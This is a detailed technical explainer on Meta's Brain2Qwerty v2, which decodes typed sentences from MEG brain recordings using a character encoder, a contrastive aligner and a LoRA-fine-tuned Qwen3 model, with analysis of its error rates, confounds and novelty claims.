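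A communication aid doesn't have to be causal. Someone who spends six seconds on a sentence and sees the text a second later could still hold a conversation, but they couldn't notice and correct a mistake halfway through the sentence.

### Could timing alone explain the accuracy?

Keystroke times can also make a decoder look better than it is. If the times contain clues about the text, a network may learn to use those clues instead of the brain signal. Jayalath and Parker Jones found that this had happened in an influential method for decoding words that people hear or read, presented in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings* (d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues, 2025).

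That method cuts out three seconds of signal from the start of each word and processes all the windows of a sentence together. People say several words in three seconds, so the windows overlap. In the recordings that Jayalath and Parker Jones used, neighbouring windows shared 91% of their readings on average. A network can compare two windows and find how far the shared part has shifted to work out the time between the two words. This time correlates closely with the word's duration (r = 0.90), which helps to identify the word because "the" is much shorter than most nouns.

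To measure the effect, the two researchers generated artificial signals made of random smooth pulses, with no relation to the brain or the words. They cut these signals at the true word times and trained the same network on them. The task was to identify the 50 most common words in recordings of one person who had listened to about 80 hours of speech:

| Input | Balanced word accuracy |
|---|---|
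| MEG, all windows together | 22.3% |
| Artificial signal, all windows together | 22.0% |
| Only the times between words | 22.9% |
| MEG, each window separately | 9.5% |
| Artificial signal without shared readings | 5.8% |

Processing the windows together had seemed to more than double accuracy, but an artificial signal did almost as well as the real one. Artificial signals also matched MEG on two other sets of recordings. The original study provides further evidence, since joint processing brought no improvement on two of its nine datasets, the only two in which every word appeared on a screen for the same length of time.

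The shortcut also made the decoder's predictions less useful to a language model. Jayalath and Parker Jones tested this on 100 short sentences that a patient might say to hospital staff, using a vocabulary of 92 words. An LLM with no brain data had a WER of 73.8%. Adding the joint decoder's predictions made it slightly worse, at 77.3%, while adding predictions from separate windows reduced it to 65.6%. When the researchers combined five brain responses to each word, the WER was 36.6% with separate windows and 79.4% with the joint decoder. An LLM can already predict which words are common or likely to come next, so the decoder helps only if it adds information that the LLM can't get from the text.

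The first Brain2Qwerty had a similar weakness in principle, because it also processed overlapping windows together. When Jayalath and Parker Jones repeated their test on it, artificial signals cut at the real keystroke times gave a balanced character accuracy of 6.8%, compared with 34.9% for real MEG and 3.45% for guessing among the 29 classes. Balanced accuracy gives every class equal weight, so "z" counts as much as "e", which is one reason 34.9% is much lower than the share of characters v1 got right in ordinary text.

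The timing of key presses therefore carries a little information about the text, but far too little to explain v1's results. Typing rhythm is probably less informative about a letter than duration is about a word, since the gap between two presses depends largely on the typist and on which fingers they use.

Brain2Qwerty v2 doesn't cut the signal at key presses, so there are no overlapping windows from which the encoder could recover their times. The encoder may still learn something about typing rhythm, but only from the recording itself, which would also be available in actual use.

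Another shortcut remains possible, because the length of a recording can reveal the length of the sentence. Yang and colleagues describe an audit of a different MEG decoder that received inputs of varying length. It picked the correct next token 66.3% of the time from pure noise and 90.6% of the time from real MEG. With inputs of a fixed length, these scores fell to 1.5% and 5.1%. Knowing the sentence length gives little help in identifying individual letters, so it is unlikely to account for much of the v2 encoder's accuracy. It could be more useful to the language model, which has to determine how many words to write. Running v2 on noise of the same duration as each real recording would show how much recording length helps.

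## From characters to word representations: the aligner

The encoder calculates a probability for every character, but its text output contains only the most likely characters. If Brain2Qwerty v2 gave Qwen3-4B only this text to correct, the language model would have no information about the alternatives.

Suppose that a volunteer types "we need more beef for the burgers" and the encoder outputs "we need more beer for the burgers". The keys "r" and "f" are neighbours, so this is a likely mistake. With invented probabilities, the last letter of "beer" could have come about in two ways:

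| Signal for the last letter | r | f | Other characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Unclear | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.10 |

The language model should keep "beer" if the signal is clear, however odd the sentence. If the signal is unclear, the word "burgers" should be enough for the model to choose "beef" instead. The text alone doesn't show Qwen3 how clear the signal was, and because "beer" is spelled correctly, nothing marks it as doubtful.

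An embedding can preserve the difference between an uncertain prediction and a confident one. The encoder derives its probabilities from its embeddings, so probabilities of 0.46 and 0.44 must come from a different embedding than 0.97 and 0.01. Qwen3 therefore also receives word embeddings derived from the MEG signal. Zhang and colleagues describe v2 as combining character, word and sentence-level representations, and the aligner supplies the word-level ones.

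Qwen3 can't use the encoder's embeddings directly. It was trained to process its own embeddings, which represent words and parts of words. The encoder's embeddings represent characters and use a different numerical scheme, so the aligner has to convert them into a form Qwen3 can process.

### Grouping and averaging

According to *Text Without Typing*, the aligner converts each character embedding into a new one, then takes the element-by-element average of the new embeddings between two predicted spaces.

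Averaging produces one list of numbers of the same size whether the word is "A" or "communication", so the aligner doesn't need a separate method for each word length. It also reduces noise to the extent that the errors in different characters are unrelated.

However, an average ignores order. "Bread" and "beard" contain the same five letters, so their averages would be identical if each embedding represented only its own letter. The conformer prevents this by mixing information about the surrounding signal into every embedding before the averaging, so an "r" that follows "b" can have a different embedding from an "r" that follows "a". Qwen3 also receives the character string, where the order is explicit.

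Averaging also dilutes the evidence for any one letter. The doubtful "f" in "beef" makes up a quarter of the average, while the last letter of "communication" makes up only a thirteenth. The dilution probably matters less for "communication", because few English words differ from it by a single letter.

The conversion is hard because the encoder and the language model represent words differently. The encoder's embeddings reflect which keys the person pressed, so "beef" and "beer" should have similar embeddings. A language model's embeddings depend largely on how people use words, so "beef" should be closer to "pork". The aligner must therefore turn a small difference in typing into a large difference in its output. It can learn to do this for words that occur often in the training sentences, but it has little information about a new word because English spelling mostly doesn't reveal meaning.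 The aligner's output is probably least reliable for rare words, which v1 also decoded poorly.

### Contrastive training

The v2 team trained the aligner contrastively, using Qwen3's embeddings as targets. Training makes the aligner's word embedding more similar to Qwen3's embedding of the true word and less similar to the embeddings of other words.

The same research group had used this method before. *Decoding speech from non-invasive brain recordings* (Défossez, Caucheteux and colleagues, 2022) trained a network to match brain signals with the speech that volunteers were hearing. From three seconds of MEG, the network picked the right segment out of 1,594 up to 44% of the time, and had it among its top ten up to 72.5% of the time. Jérémy Rapin and Jean-Rémi King worked on both that study and v2. *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings*, whose timing shortcut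 Jayalath and Parker Jones later exposed, applied contrastive training to single words, a task at which simple linear models had done badly. Even on the best datasets, the right word was among those models' top ten guesses only about 6% of the time, compared with 4% by chance.

*Text Without Typing* describes the aligner's training in words, without a formula. The standard loss for this kind of training is called InfoNCE:

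L = −log [ exp(s(z, e<sub>true</sub>) / τ) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(s(z, e<sub>j</sub>) / τ) ]

Here z is the aligner's word embedding and e<sub>j</sub> is the language model's embedding of candidate word j. The function s is usually cosine similarity, which is 1 if two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. The sum covers the true word and the other candidates, typically the other words in the same batch of training examples. The temperature τ controls how sharply the loss separates candidates with similar scores. Madishetty set it to 0.1 when matching muscle signals to features of recorded speech. *From Neural Tokens to Language* (2026), which matches EEG to the embeddings of a frozen LLM, sets it to 0.07. Some systems, such as *MAD* (2024), an MEG decoder for heard speech, use a symmetric version of the loss that also compares each target with all the brain-derived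 candidates.

Suppose that a volunteer typed "beef", the encoder got it right, and there are only three candidate words. Early in training, the aligner's output for "beef" may still resemble its output for "beer", because the keystrokes are so similar. With invented similarities and a temperature of 0.1:

| Candidate | Similarity | exp(similarity / 0.1) | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| beef | 0.50 | 148.4 | 60.4% |
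| beer | 0.45 | 90.0 | 36.6% |
| window | 0.20 | 7.4 | 3.0% |

The loss is −ln 0.604, or about 0.50. If training raises the similarity with "beef" to 0.60 and lowers the similarity with "beer" to 0.35, the share of "beef" rises to 90.9% and the loss falls to about 0.10.

Training pushes each wrong candidate away in proportion to its share, so it pushes "beer" away about twelve times as hard as "window". This focuses training on the words the aligner is most likely to confuse. At a temperature of 1, the three shares would be 37%, 35% and 28%, and training would push "window" away almost as hard as "beer".

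An aligner trained only to pull its embeddings towards their targets could produce nearly the same embedding for every word, somewhere in the middle of Qwen3's embeddings, and still be fairly close to all of them. Madishetty warns that plain regression has this problem, because it can settle on a blurred average and lose important distinctions. He wasn't satisfied with a contrastive loss either, so he added a frozen speech recogniser to check that the converted muscle signals still contained the right sounds. Even so, matching the audio made no difference to his word error rate, which was 26.14% with it and 26.10% without, so getting close to another model's embeddings doesn't guarantee better text. The comparison with v2 is loose because Madishetty used the audio only as a guide during training, while v2 passes the aligned embeddings to its language model.

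Similarity has another limit when a system uses it to choose words. *MEG2text* (2026) examines a retrained version of MEG-XL, a decoder by Jayalath and Parker Jones. The decoder aligns MEG with a language model's word embeddings and ranks fifty candidate words by similarity. For some words, the scores distinguished occasions when the person heard the word from other occasions, but these words never reached the top ten because competing words always scored higher. For example, a word's similarity might rise from 0.1 to 0.2 whenever the person hears it, while several common words stay at 0.3.

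The v2 design may be less affected by this because it doesn't have to pick the nearest word. Qwen3 receives the embedding itself and can weigh it against the spelling and the rest of the sentence.

### Learning only from correct words

According to *Text Without Typing*, training pulls a word embedding towards the true word only if the encoder generated that word correctly. The article doesn't explain this condition, but it makes sense for at least two reasons.

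One reason is that the program has to match each group of characters to the true word it belongs to. If the encoder misses a space, the third group in its output may correspond to the third and fourth words of the sentence, and every later group is off by one. A correctly spelled word is good evidence that the group covers the right stretch of signal. The other reason is that a wrong word often comes from a poor signal. If training forced the aligner to produce "bread" from a signal with hardly any trace of it, the aligner could learn to rely on accidental features of the training recordings.

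But the condition means that the aligner is trained on words that are already right in the text, while the embeddings matter most to Qwen3 for words that are wrong, so the aligner has to generalise from correct words to incorrect ones. This should work for small errors. If the encoder writes "bresd", four of the five character embeddings look as they would in a correct "bread", and the fifth may still contain some evidence for "a". The average should land fairly close to Qwen3's "bread". With three or four wrong letters, there is no such reason to expect a useful result.

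The condition probably leaves plenty of training material. The Decoder reports that the encoder alone has a word error rate of 55%, so it gets at least 45% of the words in the test sentences right, and probably more of the words in the sentences it trained on. But if v2 resembles v1 in this respect, common words are overrepresented among the correct ones, which gives the aligner even less practice with rare words.

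### When a space is missing or misplaced

The aligner preserves evidence about alternative letters, but not about alternative spaces. It divides the sequence at the spaces in the encoder's best guess, even if a space won by the narrowest of margins. Here is how different errors would affect the words "more bread":

| Encoder's text | Groups | Content of the averages |
|---|---|---|
| more bread | 2 | One complete word each |
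| morebread | 1 | Four letters of "more" and five of "bread" |
| mo re bread | 3 | Half of "more", the other half, and all of "bread" |
| mor ebread | 2 | Three letters of "more"; one letter of "more" and all of "bread" |

A missing space does the most damage. The average for "morebread" is

z = (4/9) × z<sub>more</sub> + (5/9) × z<sub>bread</sub>

where z<sub>more</sub> and z<sub>bread</sub> are the averages that the two words would have had separately. The result lies between the two and may not be close to either. It could even be closer to some third word. Nor has training prepared the aligner for this case, because "morebread" is not a correct word and so never had a target.

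An extra space leaves each part with fewer letters, and "mo" and "re" could each begin or end many words. A shifted space is less serious. Five of the six letters in "ebread" belong to "bread", so the average should still point roughly in the right direction.

Misplaced word boundaries, the most common error in Khanday and colleagues' speech decoder, may be rarer in v2. People run their words together when they speak, but a typist presses the space bar between words, and the encoder can learn to recognise that finger movement like any other.

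Qwen3 can also use the text. As a language model, it can easily split "morebread" into two words from the spelling alone, losing only the additional evidence from the embeddings. A missing space is most harmful when the surrounding text also contains several wrong letters, because then neither the text nor the embedding helps much.

### How much the word embeddings contribute

The v2 team tested Qwen3 with only the encoder's characters as input. According to Madishetty's summary of this ablation, the word error rate fell by about six percentage points compared with the encoder alone, which implies a rate of roughly 49%. The full system, which also gives Qwen3 the word embeddings, reaches 39%. On these figures, the embeddings account for about ten of the sixteen points between the encoder and the full system.

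This is a large effect, but its size depends on how the team ran the test. If they trained a separate text-only version of Qwen3, the comparison is fair. If they took the finished model and withheld the embeddings, part of the effect could come from giving the model input unlike what it was trained on. The Decoder lists modality dropout among the techniques that improved v2. This usually means leaving out one type of input at random during training, which would make the model more robust to missing embeddings.

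The ablation compares having word embeddings with having none, so it also doesn't show how much the aligner's averaging and contrastive training each contribute. Qwen3 might do nearly as well with embeddings from a simpler network that learned only from errors in the final sentence.

The n-gram model brings the word error rate down to 43%, which is better than Qwen3 manages with text alone, although Qwen3 is a far stronger model of English. This is probably because the n-gram model uses the encoder's probabilities for all characters, as it did in v1, and can recover a letter that the encoder ranked a close second. This supports the idea behind the aligner, that the encoder's lower-ranked characters contain useful evidence.

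It also suggests that there are other ways to preserve that evidence besides embeddings. Madishetty gave his language model a list of candidate sentences together with the detected speech sounds, which reduced the word error rate from 23.3% to 18.5%. Always choosing the best candidate on the list would have reduced it to 9.3%, so his model achieved about a third of the possible improvement. A list can cover only a limited number of combinations, whereas an embedding can represent uncertainty about every letter of a word at once. But a language model can read a list of sentences without an aligner, and a missing space in one candidate does no harm if another candidate has the space in the right place.

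## How the fine-tuned language model writes the sentence

For each sentence, Qwen3-4B receives the encoder's characters, the aligner's word embeddings and a prompt that describes the task. It then writes the sentence one token at a time. It can write any sentence, even one that shares no words with the encoder's text, although *Text Without Typing* describes this step as correcting the character sequence.

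### Placing brain data among the words

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed set, and the language model looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. In Qwen3-4B, each embedding has 2,560 numbers, and everything the model does after the lookup is arithmetic on such lists rather than on letters.

The tokenizer usually gives a common word its own token but splits a misspelled word into fragments. It might keep "bread" whole and cut "bresd" into "b", "res" and "d". The embeddings of these fragments have no obvious connection to "bread", so without fine-tuning Qwen3 would have to rely on what it learned from misspellings on the internet. Fine-tuning adds thousands of examples of the misspellings it has to correct here, in which an "s" often replaces an "a" because the two keys are adjacent.

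The aligner's word embeddings bypass the tokenizer and the lookup. The network takes lists of 2,560 numbers as input, so a program can insert a list from another source where a token's embedding would normally go. For "wr need mpre bresd today", the input might consist of 20 embeddings for the prompt, nine for the damaged text and five from the aligner. Qwen3's attention layers can use all of them, so the choice of the fourth word can depend on the fragments of "bresd", the aligner's embedding for that word and the rest of the sentence. A list of random numbers would also fit into the sequence but would give the network no useful information, which is why the aligner needs contrastive training.

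Researchers had already connected image encoders to language models in this way. *A Cross-Species Neural Foundation Model for End-to-End Speech Decoding* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to brain implants. Its system, BIT, decodes sentences that two people with paralysis tried to say while microelectrodes recorded from the motor cortex. The BIT encoder produces one embedding for every tenth of a second, and a small two-layer network, the projector, converts each into the language model's format. The language model receives the converted embeddings, followed by the prompt "decode the above neural activity into an English sentence:", and then writes the sentence.

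BIT passes only its encoder's embeddings to the language model, with no text. There are typically about 63 embeddings per sentence for one participant and 160 for the other. The encoder is first trained to recognise phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. BIT's language model can therefore infer the word boundaries, whereas v2 fixes them before Qwen3 receives any input. However, v2 also gives Qwen3 a draft in ordinary letters, which remains useful if the word embeddings are poor.

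The conversion can be simple. When the two BIT participants only imagined speaking, the word error rates were 16.4% and 13.6% with the two-layer projector, and 19.5% and 18.1% with a single linear layer. Skipping the phoneme training did more harm than using the single layer. Without that training, error rates were not low even when the encoder had learned from a large collection of brain recordings. This supports the order of the stages in v2, where the encoder learns characters before the language model is introduced.

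### What the training rewards

Qwen3's training task is to generate the correct sentence. The usual way to write this down is as a product of probabilities, one for each token:

P(y | p, c, E) = P(y<sub>1</sub> | p, c, E) × P(y<sub>2</sub> | y<sub>1</sub>, p, c, E) × … × P(y<sub>T</sub> | y<sub>1</sub> … y<sub>T−1</sub>, p, c, E)

Here y is the true sentence with its T tokens, p is the prompt, c is the encoder's character string and E is the set of word embeddings. Training minimises −log P, the sum of the negative logarithms of the separate probabilities. BIT uses the same loss, together with a contrastive one. With invented probabilities for "we need more bread today", it works out as follows:

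| Next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| we | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| need | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| more | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| bread | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| today | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| (end of sentence) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Whole sentence | 0.30 | 1.20 |

More than half of the loss comes from "bread", so this word has the most influence on how the weights change. The end marker matters too, because predicting it determines how many words Qwen3 writes.

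The loss depends only on the probability of the correct token. If "bread" has a probability of 0.50, the loss is the same whether the other 0.50 goes to "breed", which is spelled almost the same way, or to "soup". Qwen3 learns to follow the typed letters to the extent that they help it predict the correct word.

Training also differs from actual use in which preceding words Qwen3 receives. While learning to predict "bread", it receives the correct words "we need more". In use, it receives the words it has just written, which may be wrong. It has not been trained to recover from such errors, so an early mistake can lead to more mistakes later in the sentence.

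The drafts used to train the language model could also contain too few errors. The encoder will probably make fewer mistakes on sentences it was trained on than on new ones, so a language model that learned from its drafts of familiar sentences would rely too much on the characters. The standard remedy is to produce the drafts with an encoder that wasn't trained on the same sentences, but *Text Without Typing* doesn't mention whether the v2 team did this.

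### Scoring candidates or writing freely

There is an older way to use a language model, which is to let it judge sentences instead of writing them. The decoder proposes candidates, and a program ranks them by the kind of combined score that the first Brain2Qwerty used for single characters:

score(sentence) = log P<sub>neural</sub>(sentence | signal) + α × log P<sub>text</sub>(sentence)

As in v1, α is the weight given to the language model. In 2025, *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* used an LLM to rescore the output of a word classifier. This and two other changes raised BLEU to 1.4–2.6 times that of earlier work. BLEU measures how many short word sequences match the correct text.

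Suppose that someone types "call me at mine", meaning at home. The keys "m" and "n" are neighbours, and "call me at nine" is a far more common sentence. With invented probabilities for the last word and α = 1, adding the logarithms amounts to multiplying the probabilities:

| Signal | Candidate | Neural probability | Text probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | mine | 0.97 | 0.001 | 0.00097 |
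| Clear | nine | 0.01 | 0.020 | 0.00020 |
| Weak | mine | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.00050 |
| Weak | nine | 0.40 | 0.020 | 0.00800 |

The language model assigns "nine" 20 times the probability of "mine", so "mine" is chosen only if the brain signal favours it by more than 20 to 1. Changing α changes this threshold.

When the signal is weak throughout the sentence, the candidates have similar neural scores, so the language model determines which one is chosen. The output then drifts towards common phrases, but only within the set of candidates, which come from the brain signal. The language model therefore can't restore a word that never became a candidate. Madishetty blames this for the limit his muscle-based decoder reached, because his encoder got about 21% of speech sounds wrong.

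Scoring also makes it fairly easy to test how much the brain signal contributes. In *Integrating Language Models into Listened and Imagined Speech Decoding from MEG* (2026), an MEG decoder shortlists several words and GPT-2, a small, older language model, helps rank them. When GPT-2's scores have a weight of 0, only the MEG scores count. At a weight of 1, GPT-2 does all the ranking, but the MEG signal still matters because it determined the shortlist. One control replaces the shortlist with random words, and another has GPT-2 write without MEG. If the full system did no better than these controls, the brain signal would be contributing nothing to its fluent output.

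v2 generates sentences directly, without a shortlist or a separate neural score. Each token's probability combines the evidence from the brain with the patterns of English that Qwen3 learned in training. If the inputs contain little information, the most probable sentence is a typical one, and it reads as smoothly as a sentence backed by strong evidence. The Decoder reports that v2 sometimes writes fluent sentences that are completely wrong. A program could flag sentences in which Qwen3 gave its chosen words low probabilities, but it would miss wrong words that Qwen3 gave high probabilities.

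In theory the two methods should agree. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a text given a signal is proportional to the probability of the signal given the text times the probability of the text. A perfect generator would balance these two factors by itself. In practice, a generator has to learn from paired examples how much weight to give the damaged characters, and v2 has only 22,000 such examples. A scoring system learns English from an enormous amount of ordinary text and has perhaps one or two weights to tune.

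BIT offers the clearest comparison, because Zhang, He and colleagues attached the same encoder to both kinds of decoder. In the scoring version, a 5-gram word model built from 634 million sentences finds up to 100 candidates, and an LLM with 6.7 billion weights rescores them. In the generating version, a language model with 1.5 billion weights writes the sentence from the embeddings. Both entered two public contests, each using recordings from one of the participants, and the organisers kept the correct sentences secret:

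| Word error rate | 2024 contest | 2025 contest |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring, one model | 6.35% | 4.06% |
| Direct generation, one model | 15.67% | 11.06% |
| Scoring, several models combined | 5.10% | 1.76% |
| Direct generation, several models combined | 10.22% | 7.76% |

Scoring made fewer errors every time, and well under half as many with one model. It was also faster, taking 0.24 seconds per sentence compared with 0.95.

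The paper's headline improvement, a drop in error rate from 24.69% to 10.22%, applies only to direct generation. A 2024 system by Feng and colleagues had the 24.69% error rate. The 10.22% came from using a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to merge the outputs of ten BIT models into one sentence. A single BIT model had an error rate of 15.67%, which is a fairer measure of what the new design achieved and is still more than a third lower than the earlier system's.

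With v2 the result was the opposite. Qwen3 had a word error rate of 39%, compared with 43% for the n-gram model. But that n-gram model was a much weaker baseline than BIT's scoring system, because it uses only a few characters at a time and no LLM rescored its output. The Decoder lists only two comparisons for v2, one with the n-gram model and one with the encoder alone. They show that a generating LLM is more accurate than a simple scoring method on MEG, but not whether it would be more accurate than an equally powerful LLM that scored candidates.

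### Fine-tuning with few trained numbers

Adjusting all of Qwen3's weights on 22,000 sentences could make the network memorise the sentences and lose some of its general command of English. The LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter reduces this risk.

Most of a language model's weights sit in large matrices. A matrix W turns an input list x into an output list Wx. LoRA replaces W with

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two much thinner matrices, and only these two change during training. Suppose that W has 2,560 rows and 2,560 columns, and that the rank, the inner dimension of the product BA, is 16. Then A has 16 rows and 2,560 columns, and B has 2,560 rows and 16 columns. The numbers to train are:

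- Full fine-tuning: 2,560 × 2,560 = 6,553,600
- LoRA: (2,560 × 16) + (16 × 2,560) = 81,920

LoRA thus trains one eightieth as many numbers. For each input, A condenses 2,560 numbers to 16, and B expands these 16 into 2,560 small corrections to W's output. Training normally starts with B set to zero, so at first the model behaves exactly like the original Qwen3.

The correction has limited flexibility because, for every input, it is a mixture of the same 16 patterns, the columns of B. This restriction is probably mild when adapting Qwen3 to a brain decoder's errors and the extra embeddings, though it would be severe for learning a new language.

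Neither Meta's announcement nor *Text Without Typing* gives the rank the v2 team chose. BIT used a rank of 8, which would mean 40,960 trained numbers for the matrix above, and added LoRA to the attention and feed-forward layers. Its scaling factor was 32. LoRA usually multiplies BA by the scaling factor divided by the rank, which here is 4. BIT also used a dropout rate of 0.2, so training randomly ignored a fifth of the adapter's inputs at each step to discourage memorising.

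A bigger language model would not necessarily have helped. Zhang, He and colleagues compared models with between 0.6 and about 7 billion weights, and the smaller ones generally made fewer errors. They attribute this to the small amount of training data and to the task itself, which requires turning neural activity into English rather than advanced reasoning. Models also trained on audio did better than text-only models of similar size. This advantage may not carry over to v2, because typing movements have much less in common with sound than attempted speech does.

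### One adapter from nine

According to *Text Without Typing*, the v2 team trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of the nine participants and then averaged them. "Averaging" can mean two different calculations here. One is to multiply each participant's matrices first and average the products:

W′ = W + (1/9) × (B<sub>1</sub>A<sub>1</sub> + B<sub>2</sub>A<sub>2</sub> + … + B<sub>9</sub>A<sub>9</sub>)

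The other is to average all the B matrices and all the A matrices separately, then multiply the two averages:

W′ = W + [(B<sub>1</sub> + … + B<sub>9</sub>) / 9] × [(A<sub>1</sub> + … + A<sub>9</sub>) / 9]

These can give very different results. Take two participants, and shrink each matrix to a single number:

| | B | A | BA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant 1 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Participant 2 | 6 | 1 | 6 |
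| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 6 |

Both adapters change the weight by 6, so the average of their products is also 6. But multiplying the averaged B by the averaged A gives 3.5 × 3.5 = 12.25, about twice the change from either adapter. If participant 2 had B = −1 and A = −6, the product would still be 6, but the averages of B and A would both be zero, so the merged adapter would not change the weight.

Many different pairs of B and A have the same product, and separate training runs can produce different pairs. With nine participants, the average B times the average A expands into 81 products. Only nine of these combine matrices that were trained together, while the other 72 combine one person's B with another person's A. These mismatches do less damage if all nine adapters start from the same values and stay close to them.

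Separate averaging does have the practical advantage of producing one adapter of the original size. Averaging the products gives the exact mean of the nine changes, but its rank can be as high as 9 × 16 = 144 in the example, so it no longer fits into a rank-16 adapter. The averaged change can easily be added to W permanently instead. *Text Without Typing* doesn't specify which calculation the team used, or why they averaged the adapters instead of training one on everyone's sentences.

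A likely reason for averaging the adapters is the small amount of data per person. Each adapter is trained on about 2,400 sentences, so it will pick up some accidental features of its training set. These features differ between participants and partly cancel in the average, while whatever the nine adapters have in common remains. However, averaging also weakens adjustments that are useful for only one person. If only one participant's decoder regularly drops a certain letter, the correction for it keeps about a ninth of its strength.

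Sharing data between people helped v2. The median word error rate across the nine participants was 66.5% when the system trained on each person alone and 47.8% with the team's combined method. This comparison covers the whole system, so most of the gain may come from the encoder. In BIT, by contrast, training the phoneme and sentence decoding on several people's labelled recordings gave significantly worse results than training on one person's. Zhang, He and colleagues suspect that the relation between brain activity and behaviour differs too much from person to person.

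Such differences should cause less trouble at v2's last stage. The encoder and the aligner turn the brain signal into English letters and word embeddings before Qwen3 receives them, and these have the same format for everyone. The nine adapters were therefore being trained for nearly the same task, which is when averaging is most likely to work.

### Was v2 the first to do this?

The Next Web's *Meta's AI reads typed sentences from the brain, no surgery required* (2026) reports that Meta calls v2 the first case of an LLM decoding noisy brain activity into whole sentences. Meta's announcement does not make this claim, but calls v2 the highest-performing system of its kind. In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues list fine-tuned language models as one of three reasons for its accuracy. The Next Web also says the current design needs to know when the user presses each key, which was true of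 v1 but not of v2, so the article is not a very reliable guide to what is new.

Taken literally, the claim is wrong, because BIT came out in November 2025, seven months before v2, and Feng and colleagues connected an implant decoder to an LLM in 2024.

The claim also fails if it is limited to recordings from outside the skull. Tang and colleagues (2023) used fMRI recordings of people listening to speech to guide a language model as it generated text. *Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings*, which several members of the v2 team co-wrote, describes that work. *BELT-2* (2024) connected an EEG encoder to an LLM and claimed to be the first to make effective use of an LLM's ability to generate text from EEG. In *Thought2Text*, Mishra, Shukla and colleagues fine-tuned LLMs on EEG embeddings from six people who were looking at pictures, which is close to v2's method,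 although the output was a description of the picture. *Brain-Inspired fMRI-to-Text Decoding via Incremental and Wrap-up Language Modeling* (2025) used LLMs to decode long fMRI recordings piece by piece.

The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that version 2 may well be the first non-invasive system to use a fine-tuned LLM to recover most of the words of a sentence from MEG recorded while a person typed it. None of these earlier non-invasive projects did that. Readable output is not evidence that a system has decoded anything, because an LLM writes readable sentences whatever its input. *Unlocking Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* argues that, before its own results, non-invasive systems had not even beaten chance on the standard measures. Describing a picture is also an easier test than reproducing a particular sentence, since many descriptions would be acceptable.

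## What the language model improves and what it invents

With Qwen3, Brain2Qwerty v2 gets more words right but also more characters wrong. The Decoder gives error rates for the encoder alone, for the encoder with an n-gram model like the one in v1, and for the full system:

| | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder alone | 55% | 28% |
| Encoder with n-gram model | 43% | 26% |
| Full v2, with aligner and Qwen3 | 39% | 31% |

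The full system also stays closest to the intended meaning, although The Decoder doesn't give the semantic error rates. Madishetty takes the same figures from the v2 paper but leaves out the n-gram model's character error rate.

The n-gram model gets more words and characters right than the encoder alone. Qwen3 gets four more words in a hundred right than the n-gram model, but it also gets five more characters in a hundred wrong. Its character error rate is even higher than the encoder's before any correction.

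### Why words improve while characters get worse

Replacing a slightly wrong word with a completely different one doesn't change the WER, because both count as one wrong word, but it can raise the CER by adding several character errors.

Suppose that two sentences each have five words and 24 characters, and that the encoder damages one lightly and the other badly. With invented numbers:

| | Encoder alone | With the language model |
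|---|---|---|
| Lightly damaged sentence | 3 characters and 3 words wrong | No errors |
| Badly damaged sentence | 12 characters and 5 words wrong | 17 characters and 5 words wrong |
| Both together | CER 31%, WER 80% | CER 35%, WER 50% |

The language model fully corrects the lightly damaged draft. The other draft has no correct words, but half of its characters are right. The language model turns it into a fluent sentence that shares fewer letters with the true sentence than the draft did. This doesn't raise the word error rate, because every word was already wrong.

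The published averages fit this pattern. If a word has about five characters, including the space, 100 words have 500 characters. The encoder gets 140 of these characters and 55 of the words wrong, or about 2.5 character errors per wrong word. The figure is 3.0 with the n-gram model and 4.0 with Qwen3. So v2 produces fewer wrong words, but those that remain have much less in common with what the person typed. Errors per wrong word rise by a little over half from the encoder to the full system, whatever average word length is assumed.

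The encoder's errors also seem to cluster. If each character independently had a 28% chance of being wrong, only 37% of three-letter words would be right, and a smaller share of longer words, but the encoder gets at least 45% of all words right. Some stretches of text must therefore be nearly correct and others badly garbled, and a language model can both repair and invent a lot in such text.

Qwen3's training rewards only the correct token, so when the model can't identify a word, little in that training keeps its guess close to the encoder's letters. With the n-gram model, every departure from the encoder's most probable letters lowers a candidate's score.

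### From the best participant to the worst

The 39% is an average over nine people. The best participant's WER was 22%, which Meta reports as 78% word accuracy.

The accounts differ on how many of this participant's sentences had at most one wrong word. The Decoder reports 47%, the abstract by Zhang and colleagues says half, and Meta's announcement says more than half. The 47% is the most credible because it is the only exact figure and can fairly be rounded to "half", though not to "more than half". The Decoder also reports that 28% of the sentences were perfect, so about 19% had exactly one wrong word and 53% had two or more.

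Even for the best participant, nearly three sentences in four contained an error. Madishetty describes his muscle-based decoder, which has a slightly lower word error rate of 18.5%, as useful to someone willing to correct the text but not yet trustworthy without supervision. That seems a reasonable description of v2 at its best, too.

The spread among the other eight participants is less clear. *Text Without Typing* gives the median participant's WER as 47.8%, which is hard to reconcile with an average of 39%. With that median, five of the nine participants had a WER of at least 47.8%, so the other four would have to average below 30% to bring the overall average down to 39%. This is possible if the participants fell into two distinct groups, but the 47.8% may also come from a different configuration of the system, or the 39% may be an average over sentences instead of people.

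Meta compares v2's average word accuracy of 61% with 8% for other non-invasive methods, which makes the advance look larger than the evidence supports. The 8% probably comes from the earlier fMRI study that The Decoder cites, which had word error rates of 92% to 94%. If that study is the 2023 work by Tang and colleagues, its volunteers listened to speech instead of typing, in a much slower scanner. The n-gram result is a better baseline for judging the language model because it comes from the same typing recordings.

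### The sentence about the stairs

The Decoder quotes one failure from the participant with the worst results. The person typed "cars are not allowed on this road", and v2 produced "had she not fallen down the stairs". Both have seven words:

| Typed | cars | are | not | allowed | on | this | road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoded | had | she | not | fallen | down | the | stairs |

Only "not" is right, so the WER is 6/7, or 86%. Turning the decoded text into the typed sentence takes 18 character edits, and the typed sentence has 33 characters, so the CER is 55%. The CER is much lower than the WER, even though the two sentences are unrelated, because any two English sentences of similar length share many letters by chance.

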